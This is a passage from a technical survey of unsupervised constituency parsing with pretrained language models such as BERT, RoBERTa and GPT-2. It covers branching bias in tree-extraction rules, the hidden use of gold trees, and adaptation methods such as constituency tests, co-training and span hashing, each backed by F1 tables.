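The rule also prevents the parser from building some trees. In "the critics watched a film this afternoon", the parser can separate the subject from the rest only if "watched" has the highest score. It must then split "watched" from "a film this afternoon", so it cannot also group "watched a film". Under this restriction, the parser can build 35 of the 42 binary trees over six words, fewer than half of those over ten words and about a tenth of those over twenty. The restriction does not lower F1 in this example, because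 Penn's flat verb phrase contains neither "watched a film" nor "a film this afternoon" as a group.

Dyer and colleagues estimated the effect on F1 by simulation. Random scores gave 19.9 on the Penn test set with this rule, 16.8 with its mirror image and 18.3 when every binary tree was equally likely. They then applied the rule to an ordinary LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and uses "forget gates" to control how much of its memory it discards. They scored each word by the total forgetting there, assuming that a network forgets more when a constituent ends. The LSTM reached 47.0, almost as high as the 47.7 of Ordered Neurons, which was designed to encourage tree structure. When the highest-scoring word went into the left part instead of the right, the LSTM reached only 33.8, well below right-branching trees.

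The bias accounts for only part of that 13-point drop. The network discards old material as it reads the first word of a new constituent, so the boundary belongs before that word, and the mirror-image rule puts it one word too late. With random scores, where the position of the boundary has no meaning, the two rules differ by only three points.

The remedy is to score the gaps between words, or whole spans. A gap disappears once the parser has split there, so it cannot influence the next split. Dyer and colleagues saw no obvious quantity in an ordinary language model that could serve as such a score. Kim and colleagues computed such scores as distances between neighbouring attention distributions.

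### Testing for bias with reversed English

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, introduced a way to measure the branching bias of any extraction method. They reversed the word order of English, which turns the example into "afternoon this film a watched they" and mirrors its gold tree. A method with no branching bias should score the same on both versions. They also ran the parsing procedure on random numbers to separate its bias from the language model's. The scores are corpus F1.

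| Procedure | English | Reversed English |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting at the largest distance, random distances | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Splitting at the largest distance, random causal attention | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| Perturbed masking's splitting rule, random impacts | 26.1 | 15.4 |
| Right-branching trees | 35.8 | 10.4 |

Kim and colleagues' procedure is unbiased on random distances but biased rightward on distances from causal attention, as the arithmetic of the mask predicts. With trained GPT-2 models, however, it scored lower on English (31.1) than on reversed English (36.3), the opposite of what a rightward bias would produce.

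Perturbed masking is harder to judge. It loses only 0.9 points on the Penn test set without the right-branching bias that Wu and colleagues added. But their published splitting rule separates the word after the split from the words that follow it, much as the biased rule does, and when applied to random numbers, it scores almost eight points higher than random trees. With a BERT model that Li, Liu and colleagues had trained on a fairly small amount of text, the rule scored 35.82 on English, the same as right-branching trees, and 19.52 on reversed English. The most likely explanation is that a well-trained model's impact scores are strong enough to outweigh the rule's preference for right-branching trees, while weak scores let that preference determine most of the tree. This would also explain why Niu and colleagues still got 29.7 after replacing BERT's vectors with random ones.

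The preference encodes information specific to English. On German trees, perturbed masking's rule scores 9.0 when given random numbers, about half the score of random trees.

### Adding the preference on purpose

Because their own procedure is unbiased, Kim and colleagues could add a rightward preference and measure what it contributed. They increased the distances near the beginning of the sentence:

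$$\hat d_i = d_i + \lambda\,\bar d\left(1-\frac{i-1}{m-1}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of gaps, $\bar d$ is the average distance in the sentence, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference, which they set to 1.5. The first gap gets the full addition and the last gets none. The distances used earlier for the running example average 0.29, so the first gap gains about 0.44 (1.5 × 0.29).

| Gap after | they | watched | a | film | this |
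|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| New distance | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The gap after "watched" now exceeds the gap after "film", and the tree becomes

```
(they (watched ((a film) (this afternoon))))
```

The constituent "a film this afternoon" has replaced "watched a film", and F1 stays at 0.857. The tree becomes fully right-branching only if the strength exceeds about 4.1.

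The preference helps more when the model's distances are misleading. If the distance after "they" is 0.35, the unbiased procedure groups "they watched a film" and scores 0.571. With the preference added, the first split again falls after "they", which gives the tree above and a score of 0.857. The verb phrase is now correct because of a general fact about English word order, not because of the language model.

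The results for real models follow this pattern. Each cell gives the result without the preference and then with it.

| Model | F1 | Subordinate clauses | Verb phrases | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 → 42.3 | 28% → 45% | 28% → 49% | 42% → 46% |
| BERT-large | 34.2 → 44.4 | 34% → 55% | 27% → 48% | 43% → 48% |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 → 42.1 | 40% → 51% | 33% → 44% | 38% → 44% |
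| RoBERTa-large | 34.1 → 42.3 | 29% → 40% | 30% → 43% | 46% → 50% |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 → 41.3 | 32% → 43% | 27% → 38% | 47% → 49% |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 → 42.3 | 41% → 54% | 21% → 39% | 51% → 50% |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 → 48.3 | 35% → 62% | 26% → 50% | 56% → 53% |
| XLNet-large | 38.1 → 46.7 | 36% → 57% | 26% → 54% | 51% → 50% |

All eight models now beat right-branching trees, which score 39.4. Recall of clauses and verb phrases rises by at least ten points in every model, while recall of noun phrases barely changes. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if the models already captured English's tendency to branch right, adding it would make little difference. They concluded that the models do not capture it properly, at least as far as this method can show.

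The preference also affects how the models compare with earlier parsers. Kim and colleagues list Ordered Neurons at 48.1, eight points above XLNet-base without the preference. But Ordered Neurons used the biased splitting rule, and XLNet-base scores 48.3 with a preference of its own.

Dyer and colleagues accepted such preferences in a parser built for English, but they objected when researchers used the scores to argue that a network had discovered structure by itself. They wrote that a preference for one branching direction could be part of a theory of how children learn grammar if the theory also explained how children find out which way their language branches.

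### What a supervised parser does with the same trees

Gold trees can help a parser even when no model trains on them, because developers use them to decide when to stop training, how large to make the grammar or which layer to read. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) asked in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* how well an ordinary supervised parser would do if it trained on those trees instead.

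They chose settings for four unsupervised parsers using 0, 15, 55 or all 1,700 of the gold trees in the development set. Without gold trees, they chose the version that best predicted or reconstructed the text. They trained the supervised parser on the same trees, setting a few aside to choose its settings. With 15 trees, they used ten for training and five for choosing settings.

They also tried two ways of enlarging the training data. Substitution replaces a constituent in one annotated sentence with a constituent from another, whether or not the result is grammatical, until there are 10,000 sentences. Self-training uses the parser to annotate raw sentences and trains a new parser on those annotations, in five rounds. The table shows unlabelled evalb scores on the Penn test set.

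| Parser | No trees | 15 trees | 55 trees | 1,700 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Neurons | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| DIORA | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Parsing-Reading-Predict Network | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Compound PCFG | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Supervised | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised, with substitution | – | 52.5 | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| Supervised, with substitution and self-training | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

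With 55 trees, even the plain supervised parser beats every unsupervised one, and it needs only 15 with both additions. The ceiling for binary trees does not apply to this parser.

Ordered Neurons gains 12.5 points from the first 15 trees and almost nothing from the next 1,685. The trees evidently help to pick a good version of the model, and very few are needed. Dyer and colleagues quote scores of 20.0, 47.7 and 36.6 for its three layers, so choosing the wrong layer can alone lower the score by up to 27.7 points.

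The compound PCFG's 39.2 is far below the 55.2 that Kim, Dyer and Rush reported. Shi and colleagues traced the difference to vocabulary size. The original version kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single symbol, while the version that scored 39.2 kept all 35,000. About 80 percent of the replaced words are nouns or adjectives, so the symbol may work as a crude word class. Few researchers had treated vocabulary size as a setting, but changing it raised the score here more than any number of gold trees did.

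The supervised baseline depends just as much on how researchers train it. Kim compared the pool of frozen models with a baseline that scored only 17.0 with 17 trees, while Shi and colleagues got 42.1 with 15 trees and 53.4 with their additions. Kim used sentence F1, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that extraction may lose its advantage once 15 trees, or even fewer, are available.

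Shi and colleagues proposed that researchers either choose settings without using gold trees, or use as few as possible and report how well a supervised parser does with the same trees. They added that their results do not prove that the unsupervised trees are poor, since these may be sensible but follow different conventions from the treebank's.

### Retraining attention on a handful of trees

Gold trees can also improve the extraction itself. Zeng and Xiong's parsers UPOA and UPIO split sentences according to BERT's attention weights, which depend on two matrices that turn each hidden state into a query vector and a key vector. Zeng and Xiong noticed that heads in the same layer parsed very differently although they received the same hidden states, and concluded that these matrices must account for the difference. They retrained the two matrices on a few gold trees and left the rest of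 BERT frozen.

Because the formulas for scoring a split are differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the matrices directly. For a span that could divide at several places, the scores $s(k)$ become probabilities:

$$p(k \mid \text{span}) = \frac{e^{s(k)}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s(k')}}$$

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its splits, and training maximizes the probability of the gold trees. This objective worked best for FPIO, the version based on UPIO. FPOA, the version based on UPOA, did better with an objective that only requires the correct split to score higher than the others by a fixed margin, perhaps because FPOA overfits a small training set more easily.

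The comparison includes the Berkeley parser, a leading supervised parser that also builds on BERT-base. The scores are evalb averages. Another five trees were used to choose settings.

| Training trees | FPOA | FPIO | Berkeley parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 27.2 |
| 20 | 54.4 | 60.4 | 38.3 |
| 40 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 47.8 |
| 50 | 60.4 | 67.0 | 54.0 |
| 80 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 57.6 |

With ten trees, FPIO scored almost twice as high as the Berkeley parser, although both start from the same language model. The Berkeley parser must learn new components from scratch, whereas FPIO adjusts weights that already reflect phrases to some extent. The best FPIO run with 50 trees scored 68.4, compared with 61.2 for Shi and colleagues' parser, which did not use BERT.

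Gold trees change FPIO's parameters, as they do in a probe, so FPIO no longer extracts trees from a frozen model. Its score combines information already in BERT with information learned from the gold trees. Two results suggest that the gold trees added relatively little. UPIO scored 49.5 with no retraining, only four points less than FPIO with ten trees. Scores also hardly improved when the retrained matrices had more than about 100 dimensions.

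### Choosing heads without gold trees

In their multilingual paper, Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their reliance on annotated sentences made it hard to call the method entirely unsupervised. In *Heads-up!*, Li, Kim and colleagues tried to remove that reliance, which required a way to recognize a good attention head from unannotated sentences alone.

They started with the cost that the chart parser assigns to a tree. If a head's attention distributions fall into neat phrases, its best tree should have a low cost, so that cost could be used to rank the heads. But a head that gives every word the same distribution has a cost of zero and ranks first. Some BERT heads come close to this, either spreading their attention broadly or directing it to a full stop or a special token.

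To correct this, Li and colleagues subtracted a cross-span term at each split, so that a tree becomes cheaper when its neighbouring parts differ:

$$s_{\text{split}}(i,k,j) = s_{\text{span}}(i,k) + s_{\text{span}}(k+1,j) - s_{\text{cross}}(i,k,j)$$

The term $s_{\text{cross}}$ is either the average distance between the words of the left part and those of the right part, or the distance between the average distributions of the two parts. But this rewards the opposite extreme. A head in which every word attends only to itself makes all words as different as possible, and it now ranks first. Li and colleagues therefore also multiplied the cost of each span by its share of the sentence's length:

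$$s_{\text{span}}(i,j) = \frac{j-i+1}{n}\Big(s_{\text{comp}}(i,j) + \min_{i \le k < j} s_{\text{split}}(i,k,j)\Big)$$

The cross-span term has its strongest effect on short spans, and the weight reduces their influence.

Three invented heads for "the critics watched films" show how the ranking changes. In the phrase head, "the" and "critics" share one distribution, "watched" and "films" share another, and the two do not overlap. Each number is the score of a head's lowest-scoring tree, computed with the Hellinger distance and averaged over the different versions of the formulas.

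| Head | Plain cost | With cross-span term | With length weight as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words have the same distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each word attends only to itself | 2.39 | −0.61 | −0.38 |
| Phrase head | 0.60 | −0.47 | −0.41 |

Heads are ranked from lowest cost to highest. The uninformative uniform head ranks first under the plain cost, the self-attending head ranks first with the cross-span term, and the phrase head ranks first only when both corrections apply. The phrase head's lead is small, and Li and colleagues found that unhelpful heads sometimes still ranked high in real models.

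The method also needs a rule for how many heads to keep. Li and colleagues sorted the heads by cost, smoothed the cost curve over three heads on either side, and cut the list where the curve rose most steeply. The steepest rise nearly always came at one end of the list, so they searched only between the thirtieth head and the point three-quarters of the way down. The parser then merges the trees of the chosen heads. The table gives the average F1 of the eight models that Kim and colleagues studied.

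| How the heads were chosen | Gold trees used? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20 heads on the development set | Yes | 43.3 |
| Best single head or layer on the development set | Yes | 39.0 |
| Corrected ranking, number of heads chosen by the curve | No | 36.9 |
| Corrected ranking, 30 heads | No | 35.3 |
| All heads | No | 35.1 |
| Plain ranking, 30 heads | No | 28.8 |

Without gold trees, the average falls from 43.3 to 36.9, which is below the score for right-branching trees. The corrected ranking is eight points better than the plain one, but mostly because the plain ranking is so bad. Merging every head, with no selection, scores 35.1, so the ranking and the cut-off together add less than two points.

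The two GPT-2 models lose the most, falling from 38.5 to 27.2 and from 39.8 to 29.1. Li and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask. Three models, XLNet-base (42.7), RoBERTa-base (42.1) and XLNet-large (41.1), still beat the right-branching baseline. Their trees differ from the baseline's, capturing more than half of the noun phrases but less than a third of the verb phrases. Neither gold trees nor a rightward preference can explain the result, at least for these three models.

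### How much a choice of settings can reveal

Supporters of the older practice can reply that choosing a layer conveys very little information. Picking one layer out of 12 takes 3.6 bits, and picking one of the 348 settings that Kim and colleagues tried on a base model takes 8.4. Specifying the binary tree of one eight-word sentence takes 8.7 bits, because there are 429 possibilities. Even choosing 20 heads out of 144 takes about 80 bits, less than specifying the trees of three twenty-word sentences. That is too little information to specify the trees of 2,416 test sentences, so the trees must come mostly from the model and the formula. Experiments by Zeng and Xiong support this, since they needed only one gold tree to find heads that scored above 49.

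The argument is sound about overfitting, but a small choice can still change the score by many points. Choosing one of the three layers of Ordered Neurons takes 1.6 bits of information and can make a difference of 28 points. Zeng and Xiong's UPOA scored 11 points higher with three selected heads than with the average of all 144.

Using gold trees only to choose where in a model to look is fairly harmless when the aim is to study what the model has learned, provided an untrained model receives the same search. Kim and colleagues tested an untrained XLNet, which scored about 20, but they averaged over the distance formulas instead of keeping the best. When the aim is to parse a language with no treebank, the score with selected heads cannot be achieved until someone annotates at least one sentence.

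Some checks for reading a reported score:

- See whether the parser scores words or gaps, and whether the authors added a branching preference. If they did, use the score without it when comparing with an unbiased parser.
- Compare recall of verb phrases and noun phrases. A gain confined to verb phrases and clauses is what a rightward preference would produce.
- Look for a run of the same procedure on random numbers or an untrained model, with the same freedom to choose the best setting.
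- Count the gold trees and the settings separately. One layer chosen with 1,700 trees is a weaker form of help than a group of heads assembled with the same trees.
- Find the score for all heads or an arbitrary layer, which is closer to what a user without gold trees would get.
- Ask what a supervised parser achieves with the same trees, and whether its developers made a serious effort to train it on so few.

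## Adapting a model on unannotated text

Retraining BERT's attention required a few gold trees, but three other parsers adapt a pretrained model without any. One trains the model on scrambled sentences, another on labels from simple rules, and the third on word strings that occur more than once. All three score between 62 and 64 on the Penn test set, at least 11 points above UPOA, the best parser that uses a single frozen model.

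Adaptation trains an output layer to recognize phrases, so researchers no longer need annotated sentences to find the right layer or head. But the score then measures the model after this training, and it varies from run to run.

### Training a model to judge grammaticality

Cao, Kitaev and Klein closely follow the linguists' procedure in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*. They change the sentence around a span and, unlike Li and Lu, check whether the result is grammatical.

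The grammaticality model is RoBERTa-base with a small classifier on top, trained to distinguish five million sentences of news text from corrupted versions. A program made the corrupted versions, so no human had to judge any sentence. The program shuffled, swapped or dropped words, dropped or moved a whole span, or generated a new sentence from the frequencies of word pairs.

The parser then applies five kinds of test to every span:

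| Test | Applied to "a film" | Applied to "film this" |
|---|---|---|
| Clefting | it was a film that they watched this afternoon | it was film this that they watched a afternoon |
| Coordination | they watched a film and a film this afternoon | they watched a film this and film this afternoon |
| Substitution | they watched it this afternoon | they watched a it afternoon |
| Movement to the front | a film, they watched this afternoon | film this, they watched a afternoon |
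| Movement to the end | they watched this afternoon a film | they watched a afternoon film this |

Clefting has a version with "is" and one with "was", and substitution tries "it", "ones" and "did so", which makes eight new sentences per span. If $g$ is the probability that a sentence is grammatical and $C$ is the set of tests, the score of the span from word $i$ to word $j$ in sentence $x$ is the average

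$$s(i,j) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} g\big(c(x,i,j)\big)$$

A chart parser finds the binary tree whose spans have the highest total score. Real constituents fail many of the tests. For example, replacing one with "did so" can produce "they watched did so this afternoon", which is not English. The parser can still find these constituents if they score higher than the alternatives.

Individually, the tests perform poorly. When Cao and colleagues accepted every span that passed a given test, F1 on the development set was between 11 and 21. The coordination test accepted more than 90 percent of noun phrases but also 46 percent of non-constituents. The movement test accepted only about 5 percent of noun phrases, perhaps partly because one of the corruptions moves a random span, which trains the model to reject sentences with moved spans. Together, the tests reached an F1 of 48.2 on the Penn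 test set. Much of the improvement must come from the chart, which has to fit the spans into one tree.

Cao and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the linguists and 0 is chance, this version scored 0.73, while the one trained on corruptions scored only 0.21 but parsed about six points better. The likely reason is that a failed constituency test produces something more like a scrambled sentence than like the subtle errors that linguists discuss.

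The score of 48.2 is no better than the scores of frozen models. Contextual distortion does about as well, although Li and Lu used gold trees to choose the layer, while Cao, Kitaev and Klein used none. Training on five million sentences therefore removed the need for the development set but hardly improved the trees.

### What refinement adds

The larger gain comes from a second stage. The parser builds trees for a batch of 32 sentences, and a training step then raises the scores of the spans in those trees and lowers the scores of all other spans. For the chosen tree $t^*$, it minimizes

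$$-\sum_{(i,j) \in t^*} \log s(i,j) \;-\; \sum_{(i,j) \notin t^*} \log\big(1 - s(i,j)\big)$$

The updated model parses the next batch, and the process repeats. Every score is still an average over constituency tests, so updating changes only the model's ratings of the altered sentences.

An example shows how a parser can learn from its own output. Suppose that the first stage gives these scores to spans of "they watched a film this afternoon", and 0.1 to all others:

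| Span | Score |
|---|---|
| a film | 0.80 |
| this afternoon | 0.70 |
| they watched | 0.50 |
| watched a film | 0.40 |
| watched a film this afternoon | 0.35 |
| a film this afternoon | 0.20 |

"They watched" scores higher than the verb phrase "watched a film this afternoon", but a tree that contains "they watched" can't contain either the verb phrase or "watched a film". The best tree with "they watched" totals 2.20, while the tree with the verb phrase and "watched a film" totals 2.25, so the chart yields the second tree. Refinement then raises the verb phrase's score and lowers that of "they watched". This makes the model more likely to score the verb phrase highly in similar sentences, even without the chart.

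Cao and colleagues ran this procedure once over 5,000 sentences from the treebank's training sections and the 2,416 test sentences, without their trees. The average over four runs rose to 62.8, and individual runs ranged from 60.4 to 65.9. Leaving out the test sentences gave the same average. All four runs started from the same grammaticality model, so the range does not include variation from the first stage. In *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shayegh, Cao and colleagues (2023) replicated several parsers, including this one, for which they obtained 62.9 with a standard deviation of 1.6.

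| Share of gold phrases found | Before refinement | After refinement (best run) |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clauses | 23% | 66% |
| Noun phrases | 60% | 79% |
| Verb phrases | 33% | 68% |
| Prepositional phrases | 57% | 86% |
| Adjective phrases | 66% | 63% |
| Adverb phrases | 62% | 64% |

Refinement most improves the scores for verb phrases and clauses, which frozen models mostly miss. A preference for right-branching trees would also raise these two scores, but it would not raise the score for noun phrases from 60 to 79 percent. No single test identifies verb phrases well, so refinement evidently teaches the model something about which spans fit together in a tree.

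The model's scores also stop measuring grammaticality in the ordinary sense. Before refinement, 48 percent of verb phrases and 17 percent of prepositional phrases passed when replaced with "did so", roughly as a linguist would expect. Afterwards, 71 and 73 percent passed. "They argue did so to the agency" is still ungrammatical, but the model now gives such a sentence a high score when the replaced words were a constituent, so it works largely as a constituent classifier that takes the altered sentence as input.

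Some mistakes come from the choice of tests. The most common is grouping a subject with its verb, as in "[they 're] squaring off". Another is attaching a phrase too high, as in "[in letters] to the agency", because "in letters, they argue to the agency that…" still reads as grammatical. Refinement cannot easily remove these errors when the tests and the chart both favor the same wrong span.

### Classifying a span from inside and outside

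In *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision*, Maveli and Cohen train two RoBERTa classifiers to recognize constituents without constituency tests. One uses the words inside the span, and the other uses the words just outside it. For "a film" in the running example, the inside classifier receives "a film" and the outside classifier receives "watched", a mask and "this".

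Neither classifier can start without labelled examples. Maveli and Cohen make these with a rule:

- A complete sentence is a constituent.
- The same sentence without its last word, its last two words, and so on up to six, is not.

In the running example, the rule correctly labels "they watched a film this afternoon" as a constituent and "they watched a film this", "they watched a film" and the shorter beginnings as non-constituents. It would wrongly reject "the critics" in "the critics watched films", but the training sentences average about 22 words, and removing at most six of those seldom leaves a constituent. Another rule labels runs of capitalized words, which are often names, as constituents.

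Weak supervision usually means training on noisy labels from rules or other indirect sources instead of annotators' labels. Maveli and Cohen use the term for two things. The first is the knowledge that English branches right, which makes long beginnings of a sentence safe examples of non-constituents. For Japanese, which branches left, they cut words from the start of the sentence instead of the end. The second is a small set of corrections to the finished scores, based on capital letters and on the word that most often follows a comma. These corrections improve the inside classifier by 3.8 points.

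The classifiers then label more data themselves:

| Stage | Average F1 | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Inside classifier trained on the rule's examples | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| After self-training | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| After co-training with the outside classifier | 63.1 | 66.8 |

In self-training, the inside classifier labels spans of unannotated sentences, and its most confident decisions become training examples for a new version. Each of three rounds raised the average by about two points. In co-training, spans that one classifier labels confidently become training examples for the other. Two classifiers that see different words should make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. A span's final score is the product of their two probabilities, and a chart parser uses these scores to build the tree. Co-training accounts for only 1.7 of the 7.2 points gained, which the paper attributes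 to RoBERTa already representing much of the context.

The parser finds 74 percent of noun phrases, 70 percent of verb phrases and 82 percent of subordinate clauses, so it does well on both short and long phrases despite the rightward bias in its seed rule. But it groups rare words too readily, as in "Shearson [Lehman Hutton] Inc.".

The classifier's score depends heavily on the seed rule. When Maveli and Cohen cut words from the start of English sentences, as they did for Japanese, the inside classifier scored 11.2, barely above left-branching trees. When they cut any number of words from the end instead of at most six, it scored 19.3, the level of random trees. Arbitrary cuts leave many short beginnings, such as "the critics", that really are constituents. They also make most of the negative examples much shorter than the positive ones, so the classifier may just have learned to prefer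 long strings.

*Learning Syntax from Naturally-Occurring Bracketings* reports a higher score, 68.9, for parsers trained on a different kind of indirect label: hyperlinks and fragments that answer questions. People chose these word groups for other purposes, but the groups often coincide with constituents. Maveli and Cohen leave this result out of their comparison because they attribute it more to the supervising data than to the learning method.

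### Giving spans a binary code

Wang and Utiyama (2024), in *On Eliciting Syntax from Language Models via Hashing*, attach a small layer to BERT or RoBERTa that gives every span a code of, for example, 16 bits. Training makes the codes similar for spans with identical words and different for spans with different words, while the parser decides which spans to compare. The method needs neither tests nor seed rules.

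The layer computes each bit much as an attention head computes its weights. For bit $k$, it multiplies the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words by learned matrices $W^Q_k$ and $W^K_k$ and takes the inner product:

$$g_k(i,j) = \frac{(W^Q_k h_i)\cdot(W^K_k h_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the resulting vectors. This is the score for setting the bit to +1, and the score for −1 is always zero. An earlier parser by the same authors, which learned from gold trees, scored a whole span by its first and last words alone. The score of "watched a film" then depends only on "watched" and "film", whether the span divides after "watched" or after "a". Wang and Utiyama call this a zero-order score and found it inadequate without gold trees, because comparing codes says almost nothing about where to split.

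Their first-order score depends on the split. For a span from $l$ to $r$ that divides after word $m$, it averages over all pairs of words on opposite sides:

$$g_k(l,r,m) = \frac{1}{(m-l+1)(r-m)}\sum_{i=l}^{m}\;\sum_{j=m+1}^{r} g_k(i,j)$$

Suppose one bit has pair scores of 0.2 for "watched" and "a", 1.0 for "watched" and "film", and 2.0 for "a" and "film". Splitting after "watched" gives the whole span (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.6, and "a film" adds 2.0, for a total of 2.6. Splitting after "a" gives (1.0 + 2.0)/2 = 1.5, and "watched a" adds 0.2, for a total of 1.7. The better tree scores higher because it separates the closely linked "a" and "film" last, when their score isn't averaged with any lower ones.

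Wang and Utiyama maximize their total, whereas the chart version of UPOA failed because it minimized a similar one. They also train the pair scores instead of taking them from existing attention heads.

### Identical strings as training pairs

Each sentence passes through the model twice, with different words masked and different parts of the network switched off at random. The parser builds a tree for each version, and training compares the spans of these trees in batches of about 1,024. Two spans form a positive pair if they consist of the same words, such as "this afternoon" in two sentences, and a negative pair otherwise.

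To compare spans $a$ and $b$, the method asks how probable the code of $b$ would be for $a$:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k(a, c_b^k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of bits, $c_b^k$ is the $k$-th bit of the code of $b$, and $\mu_k$ is the probability that $a$ appears in the tree with its chosen split and that the $k$-th bit of its code equals $c_b^k$. These probabilities come from the chart and are joint over the tree and the code, so a training step on codes also changes the probabilities the parser assigns to trees.

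Wang and Utiyama argue that this leads to syntax because making subtrees easy to tell apart resembles grouping the most similar neighbouring words. That is a plausible account, but nothing in the objective mentions constituents, and small changes to it produce very different trees:

| Which positive pairs the loss draws together | Average F1 | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Only a span and itself | 39.9 | 40.3 |
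| The most similar pair | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| The least similar pair | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| The least similar pair, with the correction | 62.4 | 64.1 |

With the loss in the third row, the model produced good trees for a while, then suddenly collapsed and returned only right-branching trees. The average of 58.2 presumably reflects the model before any collapse. The first row scored 39.9, so close to the right-branching baseline of 39.5 that its trees are probably right-branching too.

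Suppose a span has a similarity of 0.9 to itself, 0.5 to an identical string in another sentence, and 0.6 to the most similar different string. Ignoring the smoothing that makes the loss differentiable, the uncorrected loss is max(0.6, 0.9) − 0.5 = 0.4. It stays positive until the span is as similar to the identical string as it is to itself, no matter how different their contexts are.

The corrected loss replaces the 0.9 with the similarity of the least similar identical string, 0.5, so the loss is max(0.6, 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.1. Once that similarity passes 0.6, the loss is zero and the pull stops. The smoothing also divides by the number of identical strings, so a frequent phrase does not count more than a rare one.

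Wang and Utiyama suspect that training with the uncorrected loss collapsed to right-branching trees because nothing balanced the loss's strong influence. A fixed tree shape would easily satisfy the loss, since both versions of a sentence would then always yield the same spans. But left-branching trees would satisfy it equally well, so this does not explain why the trees became right-branching.

The score of 62.4 also depends on the number of bits. With RoBERTa, the averages were 56.5 for 8 bits, 58.0 for 12, 62.4 for 16 and 59.6 for 20. Wang and Utiyama acknowledge that the number has to be found by trying several. A user without gold trees would have no obvious way to choose, so the mean of the four settings, 59.1, is a fairer estimate of what such a user would get. Training takes about half an hour on one graphics card, while the first stage of Cao, Kitaev and Klein's parser took three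 days on an older one. The hashing parser also needs no text beyond the treebank's sentences.

### How much ordinary self-training can explain

Self-training also improves parsers that have no pretrained model, so some of the gains above might have little to do with RoBERTa. When Shi and colleagues applied their five rounds of self-training to the unsupervised parsers, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network gained 0.4 points, the compound PCFG 1.1, Ordered Neurons 1.9 and DIORA 2.4. Self-training presumably helps because a new parser learns the regular patterns in the trees it is trained on more easily than the random errors.

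Selecting the training trees by agreement helps much more. *Self-Training for Unsupervised Parsing with PRPN* (Mohananey, Kann and Bowman, 2020) trained 15 copies of PRPN and kept a tree only if at least 60 percent of the copies produced it. The 1,897 trees kept came from short sentences, averaging seven words, but were fairly accurate. Training on them raised the average score from 46.3 to 54.4 and cut the standard deviation from 6.3 to 0.6. These scores were computed against binarized gold trees and cannot be compared directly with the others here, but the eight-point gain shows that self-training can substantially improve a parser without a pretrained model.

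Another version of the idea passes the trees to a recurrent neural network grammar, a language model that builds a tree as it generates a sentence. The grammar first learns to reproduce the trees and then continues to learn from plain sentences. Shayegh and colleagues measured both steps on one run of each parser:

| Source of the trees | Original trees | After reproducing them | After further training on plain text |
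|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Neurons | 44.8 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
| Contextual distortion | 48.8 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| DIORA | 55.4 | 58.6 | 62.3 |
| Compound PCFG | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.4 |
| Constituency tests | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.5 |

Training the grammar to reproduce the first parser's trees changes the score little, except with DIORA. Most of the improvement comes from the language modelling that follows, and this later gain is largest for the compound PCFG, which doesn't use a pretrained model. The grammar doesn't use one either, so its final score reflects both the first parser's trees and what the grammar learned from newspaper text.

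Cao and colleagues did the same with their own trees and reached 71.3 in their best run and 67.9 on average. The new grammar made 81 percent fewer errors like "[they 're] squaring off", but it more often grouped adjectives with nouns incorrectly, as in "socially [responsible companies]".

On this evidence, ordinary self-training could explain most of the 5.5 points that Maveli and Cohen gained from it. It explains less fully the 14.6 points that refinement added to the constituency tests, a larger gain than any of these experiments achieved without a pretrained model. The contrastive parser also depends on its own output, because it uses its trees to decide which spans to compare, though it doesn't train on them as if they were correct.

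### Existing knowledge or new learning

An adapted parser that scores 62 may be using knowledge that RoBERTa acquired in its original training, or it may have learned about phrases during adaptation. Several experiments bear on this by changing one ingredient:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Seed rule, with the same RoBERTa | 55.9, 19.3 or 11.2 |
| Loss for the binary codes, with the same RoBERTa | Between 35.2 and 62.4 |
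| RoBERTa replaced by BERT, best number of bits for each | 62.4 falls to 57.4 |
| Refinement of a randomly initialized span classifier, without constituency tests | 12.0 rises only to 12.3 |

The last row shows that refinement cannot create good trees from bad initial trees. Cao and colleagues reasonably conclude that their method's performance comes mainly from the tests, but the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of pretraining because they removed the tests and the training on corrupted sentences together. They also kept punctuation when computing these two scores, so neither is comparable with the 62.8.

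The first two rows show that RoBERTa yields trees no better than the baselines when the seeds or the loss are wrong, so its knowledge alone does not determine the outcome. The third row is the most direct evidence that pretraining matters, since BERT and RoBERTa received the same adaptation, but the difference averages only about three points across the four code lengths tested for each model.

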